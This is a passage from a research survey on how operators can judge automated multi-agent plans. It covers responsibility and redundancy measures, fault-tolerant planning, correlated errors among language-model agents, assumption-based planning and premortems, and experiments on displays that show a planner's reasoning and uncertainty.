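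An agent can also work out before execution whether its actions may make it responsible for an outcome. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) defines how to do this, proves that agents can use such forecasts to coordinate, and outlines how standard planning software could solve some of the problems involved.

*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the 1/k measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility, which makes the number easier to explain. But the measure leaves out reliability and the size of the loss, both of which matter when an operator needs to know how fragile a plan is. A vehicle with a backup scores 1/2 whether the backup works 99 per cent of the time or 5 per cent. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*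 (2026) accounts for reliability by using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. In one of its examples, an agent with a 0.8 chance of preventing the outcome bears more responsibility than one with a 0.4 chance.

### What it costs to replace an agent

Research on team formation deals with that loss directly. The task is to find the cheapest team whose members together have every skill a job requires. *Recoverable Team Formation* (Demirović, Schwind and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with health care on a grid of nine squares, where residents of every square must be able to reach a facility. One central hospital serves the whole grid and costs 80. Four clinics, one in the middle of each side, also serve the whole grid and cost 20 each, so the two options cost the same.

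After an earthquake, the planners can build only rescue centres, which cost 20 each and serve a single square. If the hospital collapses, they need nine rescue centres, at a cost of 180. If any one clinic collapses, its neighbours still reach every square except its own, so the planners need only one rescue centre, at a cost of 20. The hospital and each clinic are single points of failure with a score of 1, but losing the hospital costs nine times as much to repair.

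Demirović and colleagues define the k-recovery cost as the worst-case cost of repairing a team after it loses any k agents. A k-robust team needs no repair, because it keeps every skill after losing any k members. In the grid, the cheapest team that can lose any one facility without a gap in service costs 140. The four clinics cost at most 80 + 20 = 100 including the repair, but losing one leaves a square without service until the rescue centre opens.

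*Algorithms for partially robust team formation* (Schwind, Demirović and colleagues, 2023) adds an intermediate option, a team that keeps a set proportion of its coverage after losses. In its example, an exhibition expects 50 per cent of its visitors from China, 40 per cent from Japan and 10 per cent from France, and has 900 to spend on guides. A guide who speaks one language costs 100, or 150 if it is French. A guide who speaks two costs 180, or 230 if one is French. The organisers want to prepare for two guides falling ill on the day, and replacements could not start before the afternoon.

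| Team | Initial cost | Languages left that morning, at worst | Worst repair cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest: Chinese; French and Japanese | 330 | none | 330 | 660 |
| Recoverable: one guide for each language | 350 | one | 230 | 580 |
| Partially robust: three with Chinese and Japanese; one with French | 690 | Chinese and Japanese | 150 | 840 |
| Robust: five guides, each language spoken by three | 970 | all three | 0 | 970 |

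The recoverable team has the lowest total, but it could leave most visitors without a guide for a morning. The robust team exceeds the budget. Which of the others is best depends on how much a morning without guides matters, which the organisers have to decide themselves. Software can give them the three figures they need to make the choice.

Agents with the same skills can't always replace each other. A guide who speaks Japanese can replace any other guide who does, but a replacement vehicle may be on the wrong side of a ridge or may already have used its fuel. The effect of losing an agent also depends on when the loss happens. The simplest way to find this effect is to remove the agent from the problem and run the planner again, as Fox and colleagues did with a single action. For a plan with 20 agents, this takes 20 runs to test each agent, or 190 to test every pair. Each run shows which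 goals can still be met, who does the missing work and how much longer it takes. Repeating the runs from later points in the plan would show when a replacement stops being possible.

### Plans that tolerate a set number of failures

A planner can also look for a fault-tolerant plan, which is guaranteed to reach the goal as long as no more than κ actions go wrong. In *Fault Tolerant Planning*, Domshlak (2013) places this approach between classical planning, which assumes that every action works as intended, and contingent planning, which prepares for every possible outcome of every action. Often no contingent plan exists.

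In Domshlak's example, a robot has to drive along roads where it may get a flat tyre. It starts without a spare but can pick one up at each of two places. If κ = 0, it drives to its destination. If κ = 1, it stops to collect the spare that lies on its route. If κ = 2, it makes a detour for the other spare before setting off on the risky roads. It makes this detour on every trip, even when no tyre fails.

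The value of κ also changes the plan's structure. With κ = 0 the plan is a list. With κ = 1 any risky action can start a branch that describes what to do if that action fails, and with κ = 2 most of those branches can split again. An operator has far more to read before approving a branching plan.

Domshlak proved that if each action has only one intended effect, the search is no harder in the worst case than classical planning, and both problems are in the complexity class PSPACE. If actions can have two or more intended effects, as sensing actions do, the problem is EXPTIME-hard, like contingent planning. Translating the tolerant problem into a classical one let a standard planner solve it. On 30 small grid problems with a limit of ten minutes each, the planner finished instantly for κ = 0 and took at most 28 seconds for κ = 1 to find a plan or prove that none exists. It ran out of time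 on three problems for κ = 2 and on two for κ = 4.

Aineto, Gaudenzi and colleagues, in *Action-Failure Resilient Planning*, use a stricter kind of failure, in which an action that fails has no effect and the agent can never try it again. They return an ordinary list of steps, but one that passes only through situations from which the agent can still recover. A situation is k-resilient if the goal already holds there, or if the agent has an action that meets two conditions:

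- If the action succeeds, it leads to another k-resilient situation.
- If it fails, the present situation is still (k − 1)-resilient without it.

For k = 0, an ordinary plan to the goal is enough.

In their example, a traveller can get from A to G in three steps, going through B and then either D or F. D has a road and a railway line to G, as well as a road to F. F has only a railway line to G. The plan through D still works after any two failures, while the plan through F can fail if one train is cancelled. Neither plan has a spare step, so a provenance record would show every step in both as necessary. To learn that the route through D is safer, an operator needs to know which actions are available outside the plan.

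Plans with such guarantees quickly become harder to find as the number of failures rises. Aineto and colleagues tested their program on 106 problems from planning competitions, chosen from fields such as deliveries where some redundancy was likely. With 30 minutes for each problem, it found plans that survive one failure for 56 problems, plans that survive two for 12, and none that survive three. More such plans may exist, since for two failures the program proved only nine problems impossible and left 85 undecided. On 30 problems that the researchers had built with plenty of redundancy, it found plans that survive one failure for 29 problems, two for 29, three for 21 and four for 9.

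Part of the difficulty is that the number of situations a planner has to consider grows dramatically once actions can go wrong. In *Fault-Tolerant Planning under Uncertainty*, Pineda, Lu and colleagues found this for planners that work with probabilities. They too respond by planning for a limited number of faults.

These methods count failed actions, but when a vehicle breaks down, all of its remaining actions fail. A plan that tolerates two failed actions may therefore fail if it loses one vehicle that still has three to perform. An operator who reads "tolerates two failures" needs to know whether a failure means a single action or a whole vehicle.

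The count also leaves out the possibility that one failure makes another more likely. In the delivery problems in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (2011), the planner took some account of shared weaknesses by adding robots from a different manufacturer. This made the plans more robust, but also longer and slower to compute.

### Two agents, one source

Redundancy protects a system only if the components that do the same job respond differently to a disturbance. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes this principle from research on resilience, some of it in ecology. A second rover of the same make, with the same map, can take over if the first has a puncture, but an error in the map would affect both.

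Counting agents therefore overstates a plan's redundancy. Even with two more vehicles alongside the flier and the rover, all four would fail if V were false. Counting redundancy separately for each kind of threat, such as breakdowns and map errors, is more accurate.

Different names don't make sources independent either. The two maps may come from the same satellite survey, so an error in the survey could affect both. Friedman and colleagues partly allow for this by labelling sources, beliefs and sensors with a collection discipline, such as geospatial or image intelligence. If both maps carry the geospatial label, an operator can remove the whole category and see that neither route remains. But two geospatial maps may come from separate surveys, and a map and a photograph with different labels may share one faulty position fix. To tell these cases apart, an operator needs a record of how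 each source was made.

Teams of software agents have the same problem when the agents are copies of one language model. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of one model observed and interpreted the same teammate in 250 games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. With Anthropic's Claude models, all three were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. With GPT-5.4-mini, the figure was 3.5.

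Choosing models from different companies helps, but it doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlated more strongly between models with the same developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. An operator who replaces two mediocre models with two better ones may therefore get fewer errors overall, with a larger share of them made by both models.

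Researchers often summarise such dependence with a correlation ρ. As *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) explains, a value of 0 means independent errors, and a value near 1 means that the agents almost always go wrong together. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses ρ in a simple formula for a group of agents that each err with probability p:

P(group fails) = (1 − ρ) × P(group fails if errors are independent) + ρ × p

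Suppose two sensors are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the group fails only if both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the group fails 1 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, it fails 5.5 per cent of the time, so the second sensor provides much less protection than it seems to.

Under this formula, even a slight tendency to err together can cancel most of the benefit of a large group. If eleven agents are each wrong 5 per cent of the time, the correlation between their errors would have to be below 0.00007 for the group to fail only 3.4 times in a million. *The Six Sigma Agent* wrongly concludes from the same formula that the group could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. At ρ = 0.99, the last term alone is 0.99 × 0.05, or almost 5 per cent, so eleven agents are hardly better than one.

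### Combining confidence in sources

Operators may also want a single figure for how far to trust the whole plan. The confidence ratings of Friedman and colleagues, which run from 0 to 1, can be combined into one. A step that needs several things together gets the lowest of their ratings, and a result that any of several alternatives could produce gets the highest of theirs.

In the demonstration, the elevation map has a rating of 0.8 and the terrain map 0.2. Suppose that V has a rating of 0.9 and both vehicles have 1. The flier's route then gets 0.8, the lowest of 1, 0.8 and 0.9, and the rover's route gets 0.2. The goal gets 0.8, the higher of the two routes' ratings. If the operator removes the flier, the goal's rating drops to 0.2. The drop is a useful warning that the goal, though still reachable, now depends on a map that is little trusted.

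The ratings could also be probabilities. If the three pieces of information are right or wrong independently, the image arrives if V is true and at least one map is good:

P(goal) = 0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.756

The two methods react differently when something changes:

| Situation | Lowest/highest rule | Independent probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Plan as approved | 0.8 | 0.756 |
| Flier lost | 0.2 | 0.18 |
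| Rover lost | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| V's rating falls from 0.9 to 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.672 |

Under the rule, the rover adds nothing to the goal's rating while the flier is available, because that rating is 0.8 with or without the rover. Doubts about V don't change the goal's rating until V's own rating falls below 0.8, even though V is the only element that both routes need. Until then, an operator watching the goal's rating would see no change as the plan's most important belief became less certain.

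The probabilities are also more informative than the 1/k score, which is 1/2 for both vehicles. Losing the flier reduces the chance of success by 0.576 and losing the rover reduces it by 0.036, so the plan depends on the flier 16 times as much as on the rover.

Software overestimates a plan's chance of success if it calculates each route's probability separately and then treats routes that share an element as independent. The flier's route works with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the rover's with 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Treating them as independent gives 1 − 0.28 × 0.82, or about 0.770, which is slightly too high because it counts V as if each vehicle had its own. The error is small here only because the rover's route is so unlikely to work. If both maps were perfect, the correct answer would be 0.9 and the mistaken one 0.99, which understates the chance of failure by a factor of ten. Software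 can avoid the error by working from the goal's support sets and counting each element once, however many routes use it.

The lowest/highest rule has the opposite weakness in long plans, because it ignores how many requirements are in doubt. Ten joint requirements rated 0.9 each get a combined rating of 0.9, the same as a single requirement. If they are independent, the chance that all ten hold is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

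Yet 0.9 can be the correct figure. If all ten requirements are facts from one map that is either entirely right or entirely wrong, they hold or fail together, and multiplying their probabilities would count the same doubt ten times. In general, the chance that several things all hold is never higher than the lowest of their probabilities, and the chance that at least one holds is never lower than the highest. Interpreted as probabilities, the rule's results are therefore the highest possible for joint requirements and the lowest possible for alternatives.

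The rule is also defensible when the ratings are only grades. An analyst who gives a map 0.8 may mean "fairly good" rather than a frequency. Such grades can be compared, for example to say that the flier's route is no better than its elevation map, but multiplying them gives a meaningless number. The rule's result points to the weakest source, but a result of 0.8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of getting the image.

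Multiplying the numbers is defensible when they are estimated probabilities and there is good reason to think the basic elements fail independently, as with maps from unrelated surveys. Friedman and colleagues mention that Bayesian methods, which can represent dependence between elements, may also apply, but don't develop one for plans. If nobody knows how the errors are connected, the ratings of the two maps and V only narrow the chance of getting the image to between 0.7 and 0.9.

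## How are a plan's assumptions found, stated and watched?

A goal's rating covers only what somebody has rated. In the plan with the flier and the rover, the rated items are two vehicles, two maps and V, the belief that the objective is visible from a certain waypoint. The plan also assumes that the objective will still be in place when the vehicles arrive and that fog won't hide it. Nobody has rated these two assumptions because neither is in the plan's record.

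### Four kinds of assumption

*Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution* (Marshall, 2011) quotes US military doctrine, which separates facts, which are known to be true, from assumptions, which are suppositions. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) gives the example "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks", which it treats as a judgement because the number rests on indirect measurement, even though the statement looks like a fact. A planner's starting situation can contain many entries like this, in the same format as the well-founded ones.

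Starting facts are only one of the places where a plan can hide an assumption:

| Kind of assumption | Example | What a dependency record shows |
|---|---|---|
| A fact in the starting situation | The objective is visible from the waypoint | Every step that uses it |
| A condition attached to a source | The GPS sensor is on the rover | Every step that relies on the source, if somebody entered the condition |
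| A simplification built into the planner | Only the plan's own actions change the world | Nothing |
| A condition nobody wrote down | There is no fog in front of the objective | Nothing |

Pryor and Collins, in *Planning for Contingencies*, list three simplifications that classical planners share: the planner knows the starting conditions completely, every action has a predictable outcome, and nothing changes except through the planner's own actions. Under the third, a plan to drive somewhere assumes that nobody else will use the car first and empty the tank.

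The planner never looks these simplifications up, so it records no dependency on them. Adding an element such as "nothing else changes the world" to every step would tell an operator nothing about a particular plan, because the element would belong to every support set of every goal in every plan. A specific consequence is more useful, such as "nobody will park a lorry in front of the objective before the flier arrives".

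The record also omits unwritten conditions such as fog, because the planner never checks them. Refutation doesn't help either, since an operator can remove only what the record contains.

### Carrying an assumption from a source to a goal

Friedman and colleagues attach assumptions to sources through "appraisals", judgements that a person or program makes about a source, an activity or an agent. In their GPS example, the appraisal of the sensor includes the assumption that it is on the rover. The software carries that assumption forward to the position reading, the drive that starts from that position and the photograph taken at the end of the drive. If a technician had fitted the sensor to another vehicle, it would accurately report that vehicle's position, so a high confidence rating for the sensor would not reveal the problem.

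To list the assumptions behind a goal, the software finds the elements that are necessary or sufficient for the goal and collects the assumptions attached to them. Taken literally, this rule can miss a shared assumption. Suppose someone attaches the same assumption, R, to both maps, where R is that the map uses the same coordinate grid as the vehicles. Neither map is necessary, because either vehicle can deliver the image alone, so R would not appear among the necessary assumptions, even though both vehicles go to the wrong place if R is false.

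The software can avoid this error by adding each assumption to the support sets as an element of its own:

E(goal) = {{flier1, elevation map, V, R}, {rover0, terrain map, V, R}}

R now belongs to every support set, as V does, and removing it leaves the goal without support.

Friedman and colleagues compute only with explicit assumptions, so somebody has to think of a condition and enter it before the software can carry it forward.

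### What a planner needs when its knowledge is imperfect

Pryor and Collins accept that the three simplifications can be worthwhile when there is little uncertainty or when it is easy to recover from a failure. Otherwise, a planner that relies on them may give up options it will later need. For example, someone who trusts a forecast of sunshine and leaves their umbrella at home can't use it if it rains.

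Their 1996 planner, Cassandra, does without the first two simplifications. It builds contingency plans, in which the agent performs different actions in different circumstances. One of their examples has the goal of a coin lying heads up, and begins with a toss. In Cassandra's domain model, the toss has two possible effects, each with a precondition that the planner can neither perceive nor control. Both preconditions refer to one source of uncertainty, O, with the outcomes H and T. The plan might then run as follows:

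1. Toss the coin.
2. Look at it.
3. Decide which outcome of O has occurred.
4. If it is T, turn the coin over. If it is H, leave the coin alone.

A classical plan has no equivalent of the second and third steps. Looking at the coin is an action with its own preconditions, and Cassandra must fit it in without disturbing the rest of the plan. The decision step then selects a branch. Cassandra also labels each step with the outcomes in which the agent must or must not perform it. "Turn the coin over" gets a positive label for T and a negative one for H, because turning over a coin that already shows heads would undo the goal.

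Cassandra handles doubts about the starting situation the same way, treating them as uncertain effects of an imaginary first step. If somebody marked V as uncertain, the planner would have to add a step in which a vehicle looks for the objective, and an alternative, such as driving to another viewpoint, in case the vehicle can't see it. An operator reading that plan would see both the doubt and the response to it.

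But each uncertainty multiplies the cases the plan has to cover, so ten independent uncertainties with two outcomes each produce 1,024 combinations. Pryor and Collins's planner, Cassandra, does not use probabilities or judge whether an outcome is worth preparing for. Pryor and Collins also say their implementation was too slow for practical use.

Cassandra still depends on assumptions. It assumes that every source of uncertainty and every possible outcome is known, and that the sources are independent. In the coin example, it no longer assumes that the coin will land heads, but it still assumes that the coin will land either heads or tails. It also leaves out events caused by anyone else, except where its designers can represent them as incomplete knowledge of the starting situation. A person still has to decide which uncertainties to include in the model.

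### Assumption-based planning

RAND, a US research organisation, developed a method for making that choice while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book with the same title as the 1993 report, describes it as mainly a tool for improving a plan that already exists. It has five steps:

1. List the plan's assumptions and pick out the load-bearing ones, on which its success most heavily depends.
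2. Find which of these are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could make them false within the period the plan covers.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption weakening or failing.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Dewar illustrates shaping and hedging actions with a plan to drive to a restaurant in an unreliable car. Taking the car to a garage beforehand is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car if the first one breaks down is a hedging action.

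In the Army project, Dewar and colleagues identified 23 assumptions behind a proposed fighting doctrine, 15 of them explicit and 8 implicit. One implicit assumption was that American long-range weapons would be effective. Of the examples in the report, the researchers considered only the implicit ones arguably important, so a reader who checked only the stated assumptions would have missed them.

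To find out what might make the assumptions fail, the researchers told 16 experts to imagine they had been asleep for 30 years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army's missions were. One expert asked whether another country now had a force that could threaten the United States. The researchers used the questions as a guide to the changes that experts considered both possible and relevant.

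The evidence that the method works is mainly its users' experience. Dewar and colleagues write that nothing done in the short term can prove the value of a planning method, and they count this one a success because Army planners used it. Dewar's book adds other cases. In one from late 2000, his team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans seemed to assume continued economic growth. He looked taken aback, then agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had fully done so. The case shows that the method can expose an assumption that planners had overlooked, but not that another kind of review would have missed it.

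For the flier and the rover, the method starts with V, because neither route works without it. Suppose both vehicles are to photograph the objective at dawn from 3 kilometres away. The second step is to look for anything that could make V false by morning. V is based on an elevation map, and the terrain won't change overnight, but fog could still make V false. The plan therefore depends on there being no fog, a condition the domain model doesn't mention.

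As a shaping action, the operator can move the flight to midday, when fog is less likely. The operator can also take a hedging action by having the rover fully charged, so that it can reach a second viewpoint only 1 kilometre from the objective.

The operator also needs a signpost. A blurred photograph would come too late, and software that monitors only modelled facts would give no warning. Dewar and colleagues require a signpost to be unambiguous and genuine, which rules out a gauge in a valley where mist may collect without reaching the waypoint. A suitable signpost would be a visibility reading below 4 kilometres, taken by a sensor beside the waypoint. That is 1 kilometre more than the camera needs, so the operator may have time to send the rover to the second viewpoint before the first becomes useless.

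### Questioning assumptions and imagining failure

Intelligence analysts have a shorter procedure, the key assumptions check, in which they list and question the assumptions that guide their interpretation of the evidence. According to the online guide *Key Assumptions Check*, a group that includes outsiders first brainstorms and criticises the assumptions, then sorts them into supported, uncertain and unsupported, and refines the list. The check is mainly about how well founded an assumption is now, while users of RAND's method also consider what could overturn it later. An operator might need both, since fog could still overturn V the day after a thorough survey supports it.

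Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found that US agencies had made little effort to assess whether structured analytic techniques improve analysis. In a small sample of intelligence publications, the minority that used these techniques covered a wider range of possible outcomes. But analysts who choose the techniques may also differ in other ways, and an assumptions check often isn't visible in the finished text. Artner and colleagues also cite studies in which a related technique, appointing a devil's advocate, sometimes made people more confident in the view they already preferred.

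A controlled experiment has since tested a similar exercise on machine-written plans. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts that a language model had written for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error. One group had to select a step and identify what the AI had assumed in choosing it. A second group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group did neither.

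People who identified assumptions accepted flawed work significantly less often than those who answered the what-if question. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the result doesn't establish that either exercise is better than none.

A regression in the same paper seems to show the opposite, with lower odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group than in the control group (an odds ratio of 0.45). However, the regression reverses the order of all four groups in the raw data, and it makes the flawed tasks look easier than the error-free ones, although they were harder in the raw data. This may be because the researchers modelled wrong answers instead of right ones, in which case the regression would favour the assumptions exercise over the control.

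The exercise was also easier than finding assumptions from scratch, because participants could choose from options written by GPT-4o, which had also written the plans. The options therefore included only assumptions that GPT-4o could generate. The planted errors were wrong, missing or irrelevant steps, so the experiment didn't test how well people spot false assumptions about the world.

In a premortem, a team imagines that the plan has already failed and explains why, rather than asking what the plan assumes. In the version that *The premortem* takes from the psychologist Gary Klein, the leader describes the plan and announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person works alone to write down reasons for the failure, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time, and the project manager uses the list to strengthen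 the plan.

The method's best-known statistic comes from a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. People who imagined that an event had already happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. Klein later described this as a 30 per cent increase in the ability to identify reasons correctly, but *The premortem* points out that the researchers had not assessed the quality of the reasons.

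Several experiments measure confidence instead. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues had 178 students assess a plan for an H1N1 flu lockdown. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found a similar effect among 53 students who assessed a plan for responding to a university security breach. Its second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between groups and individuals, which is encouraging for an operator who works alone. But lower confidence helps only if the plan warrants it, because an operator who becomes equally doubtful about good and bad plans will reject more of both.

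*The premortem* also describes a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which is more informative because a panel judged what the teams produced. Teams drawn from 101 experienced managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. Teams that used a premortem found more risks that the panel rated both creative and plausible than teams that used ordinary brainstorming. The premortem teams were also better at finding the hard-to-predict problems that had occurred in the historical case behind the exercise.

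*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which a total of 2,345 participants predicted sports results or their own performance on tasks such as solving anagrams. A premortem reduced their confidence, but it also led them to blame the imagined failure more on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. This bias may do less harm to an operator, who did not write the plan and is often looking for outside causes. More worryingly, the premortem made no difference to whether people took action to improve their results. A list of possible failures protects a plan only if someone changes the plan or starts to watch for those failures.

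### The qualification problem

Fog is only one of the things that could stop the flier from photographing the objective. The lens could also be dirty, a bird could hit the flier, or the memory card could be full. Nobody can list every condition that an action in the real world requires. AI researchers call this the qualification problem, a name that goes back to John McCarthy, one of the field's founders. A common response is default reasoning, in which a program assumes that nothing unusual will prevent an action unless it has information otherwise. This lets a planner finish its plan, but it doesn't identify which unusual events an operator should look out for.

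Dewar raises the same difficulty with the restaurant plan, which a mudslide, a kitchen strike or a meteorite could ruin. Dewar and colleagues concede that planners can't know when they have found every important assumption, and say that a list of 2,000 is clearly too long. They recommend keeping only the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. If the list is still too long, planners should rank the assumptions by risk, which is roughly importance times the probability of failure, and drop the lowest.

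This makes a list manageable, but it has three weaknesses. First, it sorts only the assumptions that people have already thought of.

The estimates of probability can also be wrong, especially for conditions that have held for a long time. Dewar and colleagues give the example of the Soviet threat in Europe, whose eventual disappearance once looked so unlikely that Army planners might have dropped that possibility from the list.

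Finally, small risks add up. If a plan rests on 1,000 assumptions left off the list, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is about 9.5 per cent. None of them deserves the operator's attention individually, but together they may matter more than the assumption at the top of the list. The operator therefore also needs to allow for everything the list omits, and the failure rate of similar missions is a better basis for that allowance than a longer list.

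Software can help judge which assumptions are consequential by finding which goals would lose support if an assumption in the plan's record failed. Judging which assumptions are doubtful requires knowledge of the world that the planner may lack, as the flight planner did with Texas storms.

A study of forecasting gives reason for caution about whether a language model can do both. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) defines a crux as a question on which a model's repeated answers disagree and which could have changed the conclusion. The researchers collected nine forecasts for each of 59 basketball games and about 30 for each of 15 questions on subjects such as economics and geopolitics. They compared the forecasts in pairs to find the cruxes, and separately asked a model to predict the cruxes in advance.

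The predictions matched the actual cruxes less often than a random shuffle of the same questions would have. For one game, a model predicted that free throws might be decisive, but the forecasts differed on how many turnovers one team had forced in an earlier match. Reber and colleagues conclude that high-stakes decisions require many runs.

These were forecasts, not plans. Also, comparing even many runs reveals only the questions on which the model's answers differ. If a language model planned the photography mission 30 times and assumed V every time, V would not count as a crux.

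Dewar and colleagues have planners identify the assumptions and leaders decide which ones to drop, because dropping an assumption also removes the options for dealing with it. Finding the assumptions requires close knowledge of the organisation, but outsiders may be better at imagining the changes that could break them. An operator with a few minutes to approve a plan can't do all this. A team can do most of it in advance for each type of mission, leaving the operator to check the few conditions that vary from day to day, such as visibility.

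A list of a plan's assumptions improves with use, because planners can reuse its entries and add whatever surprised them last time. Dewar recommends presenting the list with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", because readers who see that it may be incomplete are more likely to add something the planners missed.

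## Does showing operators this information improve their decisions?

Since about 2015, researchers have used simulated missions to test displays of a planner's reasoning and uncertainty. In most of these experiments, software recommends a plan that is sometimes wrong, and participants accept or reject it. Many of the displays follow the same model of transparency, which here means how much of its intent, reasoning, predictions and uncertainty a system shows the operator.

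### The transparency model

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, start from Endsley's theory of situation awareness. In that theory, people perceive what is around them, understand what it means and project what will happen next. Chen and colleagues divide the information an operator needs about planning software in the same way:

- *Level 1:* the software's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions
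- *Level 2:* its reasoning, including the constraints it considered
- *Level 3:* the outcomes it predicts, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty in those predictions

Chen and colleagues suggest that levels 1 and 3 alone might be enough for an operator when time is short. They don't expect transparency always to raise trust, since a display that reveals unreliable software should lower it. They want operators to accept sound recommendations and reject wrong ones. Experimenters have to measure these two rates separately, because an operator who accepts every recommendation will accept all the sound ones without rejecting any of the wrong ones.

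The model covers the five needs of Friedman and colleagues unevenly:

| What the operator needs to know | Nearest part of the model | What a display could still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Level 3 | How reliable the plan's sources are |
| Sensitivity to change | Levels 2 and 3 | How far a condition can move before the plan fails |
| Core assumptions | Level 2, if the reasoning mentions them | What fails if an assumption is false |
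| Diversity of sources | Level 2, if the reasoning names the sources | Whether the sources share an origin |
| Reliance on single agents | Level 1, which shows who does what | Whether the goal survives the loss of one agent |

Reliance on single agents is the largest gap. A display with all three levels could show the flier's and rover's tasks, the reasons for their routes and the overall chance of getting the image, without showing that this chance depends far more on the flier.

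A related model by Lyons comes closer to covering the sources a machine relies on. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, gives the model's example of an operator who knows that a robot combines satellite images with ground sensors, and so can take over if someone compromises the sensors. Chen and colleagues also recommend a "what if" mode that lets operators change assumptions and compare solutions, which resembles refutation. In the main experiments, however, participants could only choose between finished options.

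### Choosing between two plans

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, had participants direct several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the software offered two plans and ranked Plan A above Plan B. Every participant completed eight missions with each of three displays, and Plan A was wrong in three of every eight. The errors concerned outside information that participants received in messages, such as the commander's intent.

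The simplest display showed only the plans. Another added the software's reasoning about factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest also marked what was uncertain, with faded icons and statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". Bhaskara gives the two rates, from which the share of all decisions that were correct follows:

| Display | Correct acceptances | Correct rejections | All correct decisions |
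|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

People with the simplest display did little better than someone who always chose Plan A, who would have been right 62.5 per cent of the time. Adding reasoning to the display improved the rates of both correct acceptances and correct rejections. Then adding uncertainty information significantly improved correct rejections, but not correct acceptances. Neither decision times nor workload increased.

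This is the strongest result in favour of showing uncertainty, although each participant judged only three wrong recommendations per display. The experiment also never showed uncertainty without reasoning, so it cannot isolate the effect of showing uncertainty.

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, used the same three kinds of display in a task where participants defended a base with a mixed team of vehicles. Participants performed better with the fuller displays and matched their trust more closely to the software's reliability. They also took longer to respond, which the researchers attribute to the extra reading.

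### Supervising a convoy

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments run for the US Army Research Laboratory, each with 60 participants whose average age was about 21. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated town, watched camera feeds for threats and answered messages from a commander. Over three missions, software called RoboLeader suggested 18 detours, 12 right and 6 wrong.

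Wright and colleagues randomly assigned 20 people to each of three versions of the software. The first only recommended a detour. The second also gave the reason, such as a possible bomb on the road. The third gave the reason and how long ago the software had received the report.

In experiment 1, the map showed hazards only on the convoy's current route. In experiment 2, it also showed hazards on the detour, and the reasons were longer because they explained how the software had weighed each hazard. Converting the average error counts into percentages gives these rates:

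| | Recommendation only | With reason | With reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: correct acceptances | 93% | 91% | 94% |
| Experiment 1: correct rejections | 46% | 81% | 56% |
| Experiment 2: correct acceptances | 69% | 68% | 74% |
| Experiment 2: correct rejections | 83% | 85% | 75% |

In experiment 1, giving the reason greatly increased correct rejections without significantly changing correct acceptances. Adding the age of the report undid most of that gain. Wright and colleagues think the age was ambiguous without any indication of how confident the software was, and that participants responded by deferring to the software. The finding complicates the case for showing operators where a plan's information came from. ICD 206 requires intelligence analysts to describe the age of a source, among other details, but here that information seems to have made decisions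 worse.

Some of these errors may have come from caution rather than complacency. Wright and colleagues had told participants that the detour was at least as safe as the original route, and the map showed no hazards on the detour. A participant who was unsure whether a bomb threat had passed had little reason to stay on the original route.

Participants who saw only the reason were the best at rejecting the software's mistakes, but they also gave it the lowest trust ratings. That version would have ranked last in a survey that measured only trust.

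In experiment 2, the differences in both kinds of error were too small to be statistically significant. Wright and colleagues write in their summary that ambiguous information appeared to reduce performance there too, but their figures don't support this. The average score was 13.4 out of 18 when the age of the report was shown and 13.2 with the recommendation alone. The evidence that showing the age of the report did harm therefore comes from experiment 1.

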